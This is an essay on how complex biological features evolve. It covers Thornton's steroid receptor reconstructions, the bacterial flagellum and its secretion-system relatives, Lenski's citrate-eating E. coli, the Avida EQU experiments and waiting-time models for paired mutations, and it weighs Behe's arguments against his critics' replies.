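Three more mutations completed the loss of response to aldosterone and DOC, but the receptor tolerates them only if two others have already made it more stable. Harms and Thornton call these two mutations permissive, because they have no detectable effect by themselves and make later ones possible. Selection for a cortisol receptor could not have favoured them in advance, but they could have spread by drift because they did no harm.

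Behe objected that a hormone and its receptor are too simple to count as irreducibly complex. In remarks quoted by Zimmer in *The Blind Locksmith Continued* (2006), he said that his own examples contain several active proteins, while this one has a single protein and the molecule it binds. He also told the *New York Times* that a system would need at least three pieces. Zimmer replied that Behe's published definition mentions only "parts" and sets no minimum of three. This is a little generous, because the definition says "several" parts, and few people would use "several" for two. Ian Musgrave gave a stronger reply in *Evolution of IC* (The Panda's Thumb, 2006). He pointed out that Behe had testified at the Dover trial that his 2004 paper with David Snoke argued for the irreducible complexity of protein binding sites. One of the paper's examples was the place where haemoglobin binds a single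 small molecule. Either way, the fungal ring passes Behe's stricter test, because it has three kinds of protein and a definite function, and it fails if any one of them is missing.

One of Behe's two other objections, in *The Lamest Attempt Yet to Answer the Challenge Irreducible Complexity Poses* (reposted in 2009), was that the mutations merely weakened an ability the receptor already had. This is true of the cortisol receptor, and the ring proteins lost abilities too. Neither case explains how a protein first came to bind a hormone or form a ring. But useful parts often become necessary because of such losses, so the objection doesn't count against these cases as examples of growing dependence.

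Behe also argued that selection would have eliminated the intermediate receptor with only S106P, because it binds hormones about a hundred times more weakly. Zimmer answered that this receptor still responds at hormone concentrations that are normal for many receptors, and that it responds to high concentrations of DOC more strongly than the ancestor does. The fish also had the other copy of the gene, whose receptor still responded well to DOC. Behe was right that nobody had tested how the intermediate affected a living fish, but the spare copy makes it much less likely that S106P was fatal.

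### Why a protein cannot easily go back

Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton also tried to reverse this evolution. They started with a cortisol receptor from the common ancestor of land vertebrates and ray-finned fish. It differs by 37 amino acids from a version about 40 million years older, which still responded to all three hormones. The seven mutations described above are enough to make the older receptor specific to cortisol. But undoing the same seven in the later receptor made it stop responding to any hormone, even at very high concentrations, rather than restoring the old responses.

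One or more of the other 30 changes had stopped the old form from working. The researchers looked for positions where modern receptors that respond to aldosterone have kept the ancestral amino acid, and found six. They then determined the later receptor's structure with X-rays and found that five of the six positions were on helix 7 or in contact with it. When they reversed those five changes along with the original seven, the receptor responded to all three hormones again.

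They also tried the five changes in the older receptor. Without S106P and L111Q, the five changes made the receptor much less sensitive to every hormone, but with those two mutations already present, they improved it slightly or moderately. The five changes probably weren't complete until helix 7 had moved, and once they were in place, the protein could not tolerate moving helix 7 back.

This is called an *epistatic ratchet*, after *epistasis*, the dependence of one mutation's effect on which other mutations are present. Thornton told Zimmer (2009) that the later mutations "burn the bridge that evolution just crossed." Undoing S106P and L111Q before the five later changes disables the receptor. Undoing the later changes first does not improve the ancestral response, so selection for that response does not favour it.

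Behe welcomed this result as evidence that evolution soon reaches a limit it cannot pass. In a reply that Zimmer (2009) published in *The Blind Locksmith Continued*, Thornton said that Behe had confused an unlikely path with an impossible one. Some routes back pass only through neutral or beneficial steps, and drift could carry a protein along them. The 2009 paper, however, puts the combined probability of all the required changes at virtually zero. Thornton's more important point was that the experiment concerned a return to the *same* structure, and a protein could recover its old function in a different way. In laboratory experiments, steroid receptors have quickly evolved responses to new hormones, partly through mutations that did not occur in their actual history. Epistasis can open routes as well as close them. Metzger, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *Epistasis facilitates functional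 evolution in an ancient transcription factor* that it helped new functions to evolve.

A protein can also come to depend on a partner that doesn't improve its function. Many proteins bind to copies of themselves in pairs or larger groups, and biologists usually assume that this grouping is useful. In 2020 Georg Hochberg, Thornton and colleagues tested this assumption by reconstructing ancient steroid receptors that form pairs. Pairing did not detectably contribute to the receptors' function, but exposing the surface where the two copies meet made the protein less stable and caused it to clump together.

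The reason is that some amino acids are *hydrophobic*, meaning they repel water. On an exposed surface, too many of them make a protein unstable or cause it to stick to other molecules. When two copies pair up, the surface between them no longer touches water, so hydrophobic amino acids do no harm there. Mutations tend to produce them, and selection no longer removes them. Once enough have accumulated, a protein that stopped pairing would expose them all, so selection preserves the pair even if pairing has never been useful. The Max Planck Society's *Molecular time travel* (2020) also compares this to a ratchet.

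Hochberg and colleagues also examined a database of hundreds of families of proteins that form such groups, and most showed signs of this *hydrophobic ratchet*. In UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity*, Hochberg concludes that our cells probably contain a "massive stock of entrenched complexes", many of which never did anything useful or stopped doing so long ago. That goes further than the survey, because a group can be both entrenched and useful. According to *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, the ancestors of haemoglobin, which now works as a group of four, may have begun to pair without any benefit. The step from two to four, however, brought an immediate benefit, because binding oxygen at one site then affected how readily the other sites bound it.

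## Old parts put to new use in the bacterial flagellum and citrate-eating E. coli

Growing dependence explains how the fungal ring came to need a third protein, but it does not explain how a system first came to work. The usual explanation for that is co-option, the use of old parts for new functions.

Behe's best-known challenge to this answer is the bacterial flagellum. The word "flagellum" and its variants appear 385 times in the transcripts of the six-week Dover trial, according to the National Center for Science Education's *Pallen and Matzke in Nature Reviews Microbiology*.

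### The parts of a flagellum and their relatives

A flagellum is a long helical filament that a motor at the cell's surface spins to push the bacterium along. The proteins MotA and MotB in the inner membrane let protons flow into the cell, and this flow turns a set of rings. A rod about 30 nanometres long carries the rotation outwards through two more rings, which work like the bushing around a drive shaft. The rod connects to the hook, a short curved joint, which connects to the filament. An export apparatus at the base sends proteins out through the hollow centre to build the outer parts. *Brucella and Its Hidden Flagellar System* reports that a flagellum contains 20,000 to 30,000 protein molecules of about 30 kinds.

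The microbiologist Scott Minnich, an expert witness for the Dover school board, claimed that about thirty of the flagellar motor's proteins "are not found in any other living system". In 2006 Mark Pallen and Nicholas Matzke published a table showing which flagellar proteins have known relatives, meaning proteins similar enough to suggest common descent. Matzke reproduced the table in *Flagellum evolution in Nature Reviews Microbiology* (The Panda's Thumb, 2006). It lists 42 proteins, of which 23 seem indispensable in modern flagella and 15 have no known relatives. Only two proteins, the cap of the growing hook and one that joins the rod to a ring, are in both groups.

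This refutes Minnich's claim, but it doesn't show that co-option supplied the other 21 indispensable proteins. Some of their relatives are other parts of the flagellum. Others belong to the type III secretion system, a needle-like machine with which many bacteria inject proteins into the cells of animals and plants. Sorting the 23 proteins by where their relatives are gives a more modest result:

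| Where the known relatives are | Indispensable proteins | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only elsewhere in the flagellum | 7 | Rod and hook proteins |
| In the type III secretion system, but in no other machine | 10 | Most of the export apparatus |
| In other machines as well | 4 | MotA and MotB |
| Nowhere | 2 | The hook cap |

The National Center for Science Education writes that almost all the core proteins have relatives outside the flagellum. In this table, 14 of the 23 do, though the sequences alone are not conclusive for three of those.

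The seven proteins in the first row probably arose by gene duplication. Pallen and Matzke concluded that these seven and the main protein of the filament all descend from two ancestral proteins. Copies of a gene also took on separate roles in the fungal ring. If the same thing happened in the flagellum, co-option had to supply only two proteins for the rod, hook and filament instead of eight.

In 2007 Renyi Liu and Howard Ochman went much further and proposed that all 24 of the proteins they considered ancestral came from a single gene. Their evidence came from a computer search for similar sequences, which gives each match an *E-value*, the number of matches at least that good expected by chance. As a rule of thumb, a value below 0.01 is interesting and one below about $10^{-8}$ almost always indicates common descent, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Flagellum evolution kerfluffle continued*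 (2007). Liu and Ochman accepted values up to $9 \times 10^{-4}$. They had also switched off a filter that hides repetitive stretches of sequence. Without it, two unrelated proteins can look alike because both contain long runs of the same few amino acids.

Their original paper misreported both settings. When they corrected it, the number of matches between core flagellar proteins and other *E. coli* proteins rose from 24 to 70, but they wrote that this didn't affect their conclusions. Matzke replied in The Panda's Thumb's *Correction to Liu & Ochman paper* (2007) that such a large change from a slightly different cutoff showed how unstable the method was. The biologists Ford Doolittle and Olga Zhaxybayeva, quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Current Biology on flagellum evolution* (2007), raised another problem. Liu and Ochman had inferred that the proteins of the rod, hook and filament originated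 in the order in which the cell assembles them, but they lacked the family trees needed to show which branching came first. These criticisms defeat the case for one ancestor of all 24 core proteins, but not the case for duplication among the eight proteins of the rod, hook and filament.

### What the type III secretion system shows

Kenneth Miller and other critics of Behe have pointed to the secretion system as a working machine made from some of the flagellum's parts. Abby and Rocha (2012) report in *The Non-Flagellar Type III Secretion System Evolved from the Bacterial Flagellum* that nine of the 13 proteins found in all or nearly all secretion systems have clear relatives in the flagellum.

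The evidence now favours the view that the flagellum came before the secretion system. Richard Dawkins presented the secretion system as the flagellum's ancestor, and *More obsolete Dawkinsian evidence for evolution* advises science teachers to stop using his account for this reason.

The similarity could exist because the flagellum came from the secretion system, because the secretion system came from the flagellum, or because both came from something older. To choose between these histories, Abby and Rocha needed to find the oldest branching in the family tree, which requires a related protein from outside both machines. Only one of the shared proteins had a suitable relative. This protein, an enzyme in the export apparatus, breaks down ATP, the cell's fuel, and resembles part of the V-ATPase, the proton pump that contains the fungal ring.

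In the resulting tree, all the secretion systems formed a single branch among the flagella, as we would expect if they descend from one flagellum. The researchers then rebuilt the tree 1,000 times from random resamples of the data, and the flagellum came first in 84% of the new trees. With a larger set of sequences, the figure was above 72%.

These percentages leave some doubt and depend on a single protein. But flagella also occur in many more groups of bacteria than secretion systems do, which fits with flagella being older. The first secretion system probably couldn't inject anything into a host, because it seems to have lacked a *secretin*, the ring that lets modern versions pass through the bacterium's outer membrane. Its descendants acquired secretins from other machines at least three separate times.

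One group of bacteria in the order Myxococcales may preserve something like an intermediate stage between the flagellum and the secretion system. Their version lacks proteins that a flagellum needs for swimming and proteins that a secretion system needs for injection. Yet every fully sequenced member of the group has kept it, with the genes in much the same order, even though the species diverged long ago. Abby and Rocha reasonably infer that it does something useful, but they don't know what.

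This history weakens Orr's objection that evolution is unlikely to co-opt many parts at once. A large group of flagellar parts does seem to have taken on a new function together. This was possible because the parts were already useful as a unit that exported proteins.

The secretion system also shows that a flagellum missing many of its parts can still be useful, even though it can't propel the cell. But the secretion system descends from the flagellum, so it isn't evidence that an exporter existed first, although one may well have.

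For the same reason, we can learn little about where the flagellum's parts came from by looking at the ten proteins in the second row of the table. The four in the third row are better clues. Relatives of MotA and MotB use the flow of protons to power other work in the cell's membranes, and the export enzyme has relatives in proton pumps. Snyder, Loman and colleagues note in *Bacterial flagellar diversity and evolution* that a third motor protein, FliG, resembles a magnesium transporter. Even these resemblances show only that the proteins share ancestry, not which job came first.

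Biologists are also still revising the list of necessary parts. In *FliO is an evolutionarily conserved yet diversified core component*, Andrianova, Dobbins and colleagues (2025) found that FliO, a protein that seemed to be missing from some flagella, is a core part of the export apparatus. Earlier surveys had overlooked it because its sequence varies so much. It had no known relatives in 2006, so the last row of the table may now need a third protein. However, Snyder and colleagues describe the export enzyme as dispensable, whereas the 2006 table treats it as indispensable.

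Flagella in one order of bacteria have four essential genes of their own, according to *Structural and regulatory determinants of flagellar motility in Rhodobacterales*. We would expect such differences if flagella keep acquiring parts that later become necessary, as Muller described. Flagella can also lose parts, so a simple modern flagellum need not resemble an early one. *The evolutionary path of chemosensory and flagellar macromolecular machines in Campylobacterota* reports that some lineages lost supporting parts of a motor that their common ancestor probably had.

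Duplication explains several of the flagellum's parts and co-option probably explains others, but no one yet knows in what order the steps happened or what the earliest versions did.

### How one population came to eat citrate

A much simpler case of co-option happened in Richard Lenski's laboratory. In 1988 Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain. Each day, his team moved 1% of every culture into fresh medium, where the cells multiplied until they ran out of glucose. Growing back to full size took about 6.6 generations a day, since $2^{6.64} \approx 100$. Every 500 generations the team froze samples, so they could later revive cells from before and after the change.

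The medium also contained about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. The citrate was there to bind metals. *E. coli* can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species. *E. coli* has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it normally switches the gene on only when there is no oxygen.

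By generation 31,500, one of the twelve populations contained cells that could grow very weakly on citrate. After generation 33,000 their descendants became dominant, and the population grew several times larger. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) sequenced 29 samples from this population and divided its history into three stages. *Potentiation* produced a genetic background in which a further mutation could enable growth on citrate. This ability appeared in a weak form during *actualisation* and became effective during *refinement*.

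In the actualisation stage, a copying error duplicated a 2,933-letter stretch of DNA that included *citT*. This put one copy of *citT* under the control of a neighbouring gene's *promoter*, the stretch of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. This promoter was active in the presence of oxygen, so the cell now made the same transporter when oxygen was present.

To test this explanation, the researchers inserted the new promoter in front of *citT* in a cell from the same population. The cell had been unable to eat citrate, and it gained a weak ability to do so. They also examined 13 cells that had descended from a citrate-eating cell but had lost the ability, and all 13 had lost the duplication.

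The ability was very weak at first. After running out of glucose, the engineered cells took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, while in Lenski's experiment the next transfer came within a day. Even so, they had an advantage of about 1% in competition with otherwise identical cells.

Refinement came partly from further copying. By generation 33,000, some cells had nine copies of the duplicated stretch in a row, which put eight copies of *citT* under the new promoter. When the researchers gave many copies of this new arrangement of promoter and gene to a cell that had none, that cell grew on citrate about as well as the cells from generation 33,000.

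### Replaying the experiment

The long wait has two possible explanations. The mutation that switched on *citT* may have been rare but equally likely at any time, or earlier mutations may have made the trait easier to evolve. Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008 by restarting evolution from 270 samples taken at different points in the population's history. If rarity alone explained the wait, early samples should have produced citrate-eaters as readily as later ones, but all 17 new citrate-eating mutants came from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. Separate measurements confirmed that the successful samples produced such mutants at a higher rate, though still very rarely.

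In 2012 Blount and colleagues worked out where many of these samples belonged in the population's family tree. Three branches had existed side by side for more than 10,000 generations before the trait appeared. In the replays, citrate-eaters evolved from 8 of 37 samples (22%) in the branch that had originally produced them, but from only 4 of 152 (3%) in the other two branches combined. Since all three branches could produce the trait but one did so much more often, the researchers inferred at least two potentiating mutations, one before the branches separated and another in the successful branch.

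Potentiation could have made the right DNA rearrangement more likely, or it could have made a working citrate transporter more useful. To test the second possibility, Blount and colleagues put many copies of the new arrangement into the original ancestor and into cells from all three branches. All of them could then grow on citrate, but only the cell from the successful branch grew quickly and reliably.

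The replays also supported the second possibility. The new mutants had activated *citT* in several ways. Eight had duplications with different boundaries, and six had a mobile piece of DNA inserted near the gene. If potentiation had worked by making one particular rearrangement more likely, the mutants should have been more alike. But the researchers could not rule out a general increase in rearrangements. They also failed to put a single copy of the arrangement into the ancestor, so they tested the ancestor with an unusually strong version of the trait rather than the weak version that first appeared.

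### Was the long history necessary?

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (the same Minnich who was an expert witness at Dover) argued in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016) that the long wait resulted from the design of Lenski's experiment. They gave bacteria citrate alone or citrate with a little glucose or glycerol, and transferred some cultures weekly instead of daily and others not at all. They obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. Bacteria without *citT* never gained the ability. Four sequenced strains had the same general kind of mutations as Lenski's population.

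This is good evidence that *E. coli* doesn't need 31,000 generations to evolve citrate use. It also fits the 60-hour delay that Blount and colleagues measured, because cells that need more than two days to start growing on citrate benefit much more from a weekly transfer than from a daily one. But most of the mutants came from another strain, K-12. In the experiments with citrate at Lenski's concentration, his strain evolved citrate use in 6 of 12 flasks. Lenski's medium contained glucose, but only one of those six flasks did. All six mutants had the weak form of the trait.

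Van Hofwegen and colleagues attribute the difference between the strains to a second transporter, DctA. The CitT protein swaps citrate for succinate or a similar molecule, so the cell gains six carbon atoms and loses four. DctA can recover the succinate, but a defect in Lenski's strain stops it from switching on the *dctA* gene. An extra mutation can get around the defect.

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) use this to argue that the trait didn't depend on potentiation. They put the chance of activating *citT* at about $10^{-5}$ and the chance of the required *dctA* mutation at about $10^{-9}$ or less. Multiplying these gives roughly $10^{-14}$, and they say that about $10^{14}$ cells had lived by generation 33,000. But this calculation leaves out any selection between the two mutations. The sequenced citrate-eaters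 from before generation 33,000 did not have the *dctA* mutation, and their weak ability to use citrate may already have given them a small advantage. The calculation also does not explain why later samples did better than earlier ones in the replays.

According to Minnich and Hovde, Lenski and others reply that experiments with such different selection are irrelevant to how the trait arose in his populations. That seems too strong, since the faster experiments help to explain why the wait was so long. But Lenski claimed that history mattered under the conditions of his own experiment, and a faster result under other conditions does not refute that. Taylor's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* describes the dispute as more about semantics than science. That fits the arguments over whether the citrate-eaters are a new species or contain "new genetic information". But whether earlier mutations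 changed the chance of evolving the trait is an empirical question, and the replays suggest that they did.

Later work suggests that competition also contributed to the delay. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that the first citrate mutation would have been slightly beneficial even in the original ancestor. Early in the experiment, however, many other mutations offered larger benefits. If one lineage gains 1% per generation on the original type and another gains 10%, then after 100 generations the first has grown 2.7-fold relative to the original type and the second almost 14,000-fold. These bacteria don't combine mutations from different lineages, so the second lineage would usually eliminate the first. A weak ability to eat citrate had a better chance of surviving once large improvements had become rare.

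Some of the earlier mutations also changed how much the cell benefited from using citrate. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, identified one that improved growth on acetate, a waste product of other cells, and later helped keep the weak citrate-eaters from going extinct. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* reports that access to citrate had been harmful before the population adapted to acetate. This is compatible with a slight benefit in the original ancestor if the effect switched between beneficial and harmful more than once.

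### A flat line with changes underneath

This population's growth on citrate stayed flat for about 31,000 generations and then rose steeply over the next 2,000. During the flat period, mutations spread that would later make citrate use possible or more valuable. At least one of them was already useful for a different reason, so selection could favour it regardless of its effect on citrate use. The population's overall fitness kept rising during this period as the bacteria adapted to the rest of their environment. The later rise in growth on citrate happened in stages, since the first citrate-eaters were barely better off than their neighbours and improved through further mutations.

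Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012) found in *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* that by generation 50,000, three of the other populations in the experiment needed citrate to grow best on glucose. These bacteria couldn't eat citrate but had come to rely on it to bind iron. A test for growth on citrate would miss this dependence, which became apparent only when researchers compared the bacteria's growth with and without citrate.

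Blount and colleagues could detect potentiation because they had frozen cells and could restart evolution from them. Researchers can similarly restart training from saved copies of a neural network to look for changes that occur during a loss plateau, a long stretch in which the loss hardly falls.

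## Simulated evolution and the wait for combined mutations

Lenski's team could restart evolution from frozen samples, but the samples did not preserve every mutation that had occurred. A simulation can record every mutation. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues traced the full ancestry of computer programs that had evolved to do a task requiring dozens of instructions.

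### Programs that copy themselves

Avida is software in which short programs copy themselves, with occasional mistakes, and compete for space. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from 26 kinds. The ancestor in this experiment had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. A population contained 3,600 programs, and each new copy replaced a neighbour. A copy of the ancestor had 0.225 mutations on average, each of which changed, removed or added an instruction.

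A program that ran faster left more copies, and it could gain speed by performing logic operations on pairs of 32-digit binary numbers. Only one of the 26 instructions, *nand*, does any logic. It compares two numbers digit by digit and gives 0 where both digits are 1, and 1 everywhere else. The hardest operation, EQU ("equals"), gives 1 wherever the two digits match. It takes at least five *nand* steps, as in this example with two four-digit numbers, A = 1100 and B = 1010:

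| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *nand* of A and B | 0111 |
| 2 | *nand* of A and the result of step 1 | 1011 |
| 3 | *nand* of B and the result of step 1 | 1101 |
| 4 | *nand* of the results of steps 2 and 3 | 0110 |
| 5 | *nand* of the result of step 4 with itself | 1001 |

The final result has a 1 in the first and last places, where A and B match. A program also needs instructions to fetch, move and output the numbers. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

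The researchers rewarded nine operations. Performing an operation that required at least $n$ *nand* steps multiplied a program's speed by $2^n$, so the simplest doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. Some of the simpler operations are partial results in computing EQU. In the table, steps 1 and 4 are rewarded operations, and step 4 marks the digits that differ.

Under these conditions, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. The researchers then ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None of them evolved it, even though they tested more programs, an average of about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million. As in the two-weight network that starts with both weights at zero, no small change made a difference that could guide the next one.

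However, no particular simpler operation was necessary. The researchers also ran ten populations under each of the 36 reward schemes that left out one or two of the eight simpler operations. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, and in 124 of the 360 populations (34%) overall. It evolved in 46% of populations when every operation earned a reward, but the difference could be due to chance.

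### The route to EQU

In the population the researchers studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps, where a step is a generation in which a program differed from its parent. Of these, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful.

Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3%, but two lowered it by more than half. One of these, at step 110, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest operations. Only two programs ever had this damaged version, and the next mutation in their line produced EQU. To test whether the damage was a coincidence, the researchers reversed the step 110 mutation in the first program that could perform EQU. The program lost EQU, so the mutation that had been harmful one step earlier was now essential. They found the same pattern in two of the other 22 populations that evolved EQU.

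That first program had 60 instructions. When the researchers replaced them one at a time with a blank, they found that EQU depended on 35 of them, 22 of which were also necessary for simpler operations. Evolution had added 27 of the 35 since the ancestor, and 26 of those 27 were in place before any program in the line could perform EQU. The last mutation therefore supplied the last of the 35 necessary instructions, most of which already had other uses.

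This program passes Behe's test of removing one part at a time, and it evolved largely by co-option. Interlocking also contributed, because mutations that were merely useful for simpler operations became necessary for EQU. The earlier working programs were *stepping stones*, states from which a later one is easier to reach. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed the ability to perform at least one simpler operation, and in 20 it would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward.

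The routes to EQU varied widely, taking between 51 and 721 steps. One step before EQU appeared, the programs could perform between four and eight of the simpler operations, but each of those operations was missing from at least one program. The mutations that produced EQU included changed instructions, insertions, a duplication and deletions.

The number of indispensable instructions ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28. The program with 17 seemed to need fewer instructions than the researchers' own 19-instruction program, but it also contained instructions that served as backups for one another. Removing one instruction at a time did not reveal these, so the counts are minimum estimates.

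### Whether the rewards decided the result

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a task with simpler tasks inside it and rewarding the simpler ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, and that EQU never evolved without them.

This is a good answer to the claim that selection cannot build a system with dozens of necessary parts, but it doesn't show that useful intermediates are as common in nature as they were in Avida. The researchers knew how many *nand* steps each operation required and set the rewards accordingly, whereas nobody set rewards for the ancestors of a flagellum. In their review of the experiment, *Evolution: The erratic path towards complexity*, Barton and Zuidema (2003) note that population genetics can't settle this either, because it can predict how a population will change only if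 we already know which variants are possible and how fit each one is.

The size of the rewards also matters. Rewards multiply together, so a program that performed all nine operations got $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times as much running time as a program of the same length that performed none. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* (2011), Nelson and Sanford found that no new operations evolved in Avida when mutations changed fitness by about 7.5% or less. This may be partly because performing an operation takes time. The ancestor executed 189 instructions to make one copy of itself, so 14 extra instructions would cancel out a 7.5% reward.

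Their result is a good reason not to treat Avida's speed as typical. But selection doesn't always need an advantage as large as 7.5%, since the first citrate-eating mutation in Lenski's bacteria gave an advantage of only about 1%.

### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

Three cases in which a harmful mutation preceded EQU don't show how much such mutations matter in general. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (Covert and colleagues, 2013) measured this by comparing ordinary Avida populations with ones in which harmful mutations could not occur. In the long run, the ordinary populations reached significantly higher fitness, because some harmful mutations led to combinations that the other populations could not reach. Harmful mutations also helped complex operations to evolve.

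The benefit shrank or disappeared when the researchers substantially raised or lowered the mutation rate, but it survived when programs exchanged parts in a form of sex. Similar reversals also appeared outside Avida, in simulations of evolving RNA molecules. In *From Bad to Good*, Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) found that initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as initially beneficial ones, and that many of the harmful ones had become beneficial by the time they spread.

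Barton and Zuidema were not surprised by the harmful steps in Avida. A harmful mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction $\delta$ typically persists for about $1/\delta$ generations, and during that time a second mutation may turn it into an advantage. They point out that this happens often in Avida because its mutation rate is high, at 0.0025 per instruction copied. A common estimate for a letter of DNA is about $10^{-8}$ per generation, 250,000 times lower. They say selection would be unlikely to pick up such pairs of mutations at an appreciable rate in most real organisms. Paired letters in RNA molecules are one exception, where a harmful change to one letter is often followed by a matching change to its partner.

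### How long two mutations take

Suppose a feature requires two mutations and neither helps without the other. In a large population, while the first mutation is still rare, the second can occur in one of its few carriers. Biologists call this *stochastic tunnelling*. The two mutations therefore don't have to occur in the same birth, and the first doesn't have to spread through the whole population before the second occurs.

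In *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (2009), Weissman, Desai and colleagues calculate how long a population of $N$ individuals that reproduce asexually takes to acquire two mutations that are beneficial together. The first mutation occurs at rate $\mu_0$ per individual per generation and lowers fitness by $\delta$, which may be zero. The second occurs at rate $\mu_1$ among carriers of the first, and the double mutant has a fitness advantage $s$.

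When the first mutation is harmless, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A new single mutant starts a family of carriers, whose size rises and falls by chance. Most families soon die out, but about one in $T$ lasts for $T$ generations, and such a family grows to roughly $T$ members.
2. A family of about $T$ members that lasts for about $T$ generations gives the second mutation roughly $T^2$ chances to occur.
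3. Even a beneficial double mutant usually dies out by accident, and survives to spread with a probability of about $s$. Each chance therefore succeeds with probability $\mu_1 s$.
4. A family is likely to succeed once $T^2$ reaches $1/(\mu_1 s)$, which means that it must last for about $1/\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$ generations. The probability that it lasts so long is about $\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$.

If the first mutation is harmful, its family rarely grows beyond $1/\delta$ members. A small cost makes no difference, because the family can still reach the size it needs. With a larger cost, the probability of success falls to $\mu_1 s/\delta$. Since $N\mu_0$ single mutants arise in each generation, the average wait in generations is

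$$\tau \approx \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{N\mu_0\sqrt{\mu_1 s}} & \text{when } \delta \text{ is much less than } 2\sqrt{\mu_1 s} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\delta}{N\mu_0\,\mu_1 s} & \text{when } \delta \text{ is much more than } 2\sqrt{\mu_1 s} \end{cases}$$

Both formulas assume that new single mutants are rare ($N\mu_0$ is much less than 1) and that the population is large enough for a successful family to remain a small part of it. For a harmless first mutation, the second assumption requires $N$ to be much larger than $1/\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$.

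For example, take a population of one million, mutation rates of $10^{-8}$ and an advantage of 1% for the double mutant. Then $\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$ is $10^{-5}$, and the formulas apply because the population is ten times the threshold of 100,000. The table adds two simpler cases for comparison:

| What the feature requires | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|
| One mutation, with an advantage of 1% | 10 thousand |
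| Two mutations, the first harmless | 10 million |
| Two mutations, the first with a cost of 0.1% | 1 billion |
| Two mutations in the same birth | 1 trillion |

If the first mutation is harmless, needing a second therefore makes the wait a thousand times longer, whereas multiplying the two mutation rates would suggest a hundred million times longer. If the first reduces fitness by 0.1%, too little to notice in most experiments, the wait grows by another factor of a hundred.

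Population size affects how the two mutations come together as well as how long they take. With 10,000 individuals, a harmless single mutant usually takes over by drift before the second mutation occurs, and the wait is about $1/\mu_0$, or 100 million generations. With 10 billion, as in many populations of microbes, many families of single mutants exist at once. Weissman and colleagues' formula for that case, $\sqrt{\pi/(2N\mu_0\mu_1 s)}$, gives a wait of about 12,500 generations.

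Behe's claim that indirect routes become rapidly less likely as the number of parts grows is close to right for routes through clearly harmful stages, but much too strong for routes through harmless ones. In a population of ten million with the same mutation rates and advantage, needing three mutations instead of two lengthens the wait from about a million generations to about 32 million if every intermediate is harmless. But if every intermediate reduces fitness by 0.1%, each further mutation multiplies the wait by $\delta/\mu$, or 100,000.

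Sex can shorten the wait by bringing two mutations together, or lengthen it by separating them. In *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations* (2010), Weissman, Feldman and Fisher found that a little mixing of genes can make the wait up to several orders of magnitude shorter, while a lot makes it longer. The effect switches from shortening to lengthening when the rate of mixing between the two genes is about equal to the advantage of the double mutant.

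### The dispute between Behe and his critics

In 2004 Behe and the physicist David Snoke modelled protein features that require at least two changed amino acids. They assumed that the changes occur in a spare copy of a gene and bring no benefit until all are present. They concluded that a population would need about a billion members to acquire such a feature within 100 million generations.

The geneticist Michael Lynch replied in 2005 that this result came from unrealistic assumptions, and that proteins could acquire such features within a million years in populations of moderate size. In his model, a harmless first mutation can spread in the original gene before the gene is duplicated. Durrett and Schmidt (2008), in *Waiting for two mutations*, add that Behe and Snoke's calculation omits the effect of a growing family of single mutants. This effect produces the square root in the formula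 above.

Durrett and Schmidt then calculated waiting times for a change in gene control. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on or off by binding to short stretches of DNA. In their example, one mutation damages a ten-letter binding site, and another creates a new site from a nearby stretch that already matches nine of the ten letters.

For fruit flies, with a population of 2.5 million, they estimated that the double mutant would first appear after a few thousand years. Most new mutants die out, so it would take longer for one to spread, about 9 million years with no advantage and about 400,000 with an advantage of 0.01%. For humans, they assumed a population of 10,000, which reflects our low genetic diversity rather than the number of people alive today. The double mutant would take 216 million years to appear according to the formula, or 162 million in their simulations.

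Behe had argued for a far longer wait in humans than Durrett and Schmidt calculated. In *The Edge of Evolution* (2007), he estimated that resistance to the drug chloroquine arises in about one malaria parasite in $10^{20}$. He attributed this rarity to the need for two particular changes in one protein, and calculated that humans would wait $10^{15}$ years for a similar pair of mutations. Durrett and Schmidt pointed out that this is about five million times as long as their own estimate.

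Their comparison is unfair in one respect. In their example, the first mutation can be any of 30 changes, three at each of ten letters, but the second must be one particular change. If the first also had to be one particular change, their formula would give a wait of about 6.5 billion years, and Behe's estimate would be about 150,000 times too long rather than five million times.

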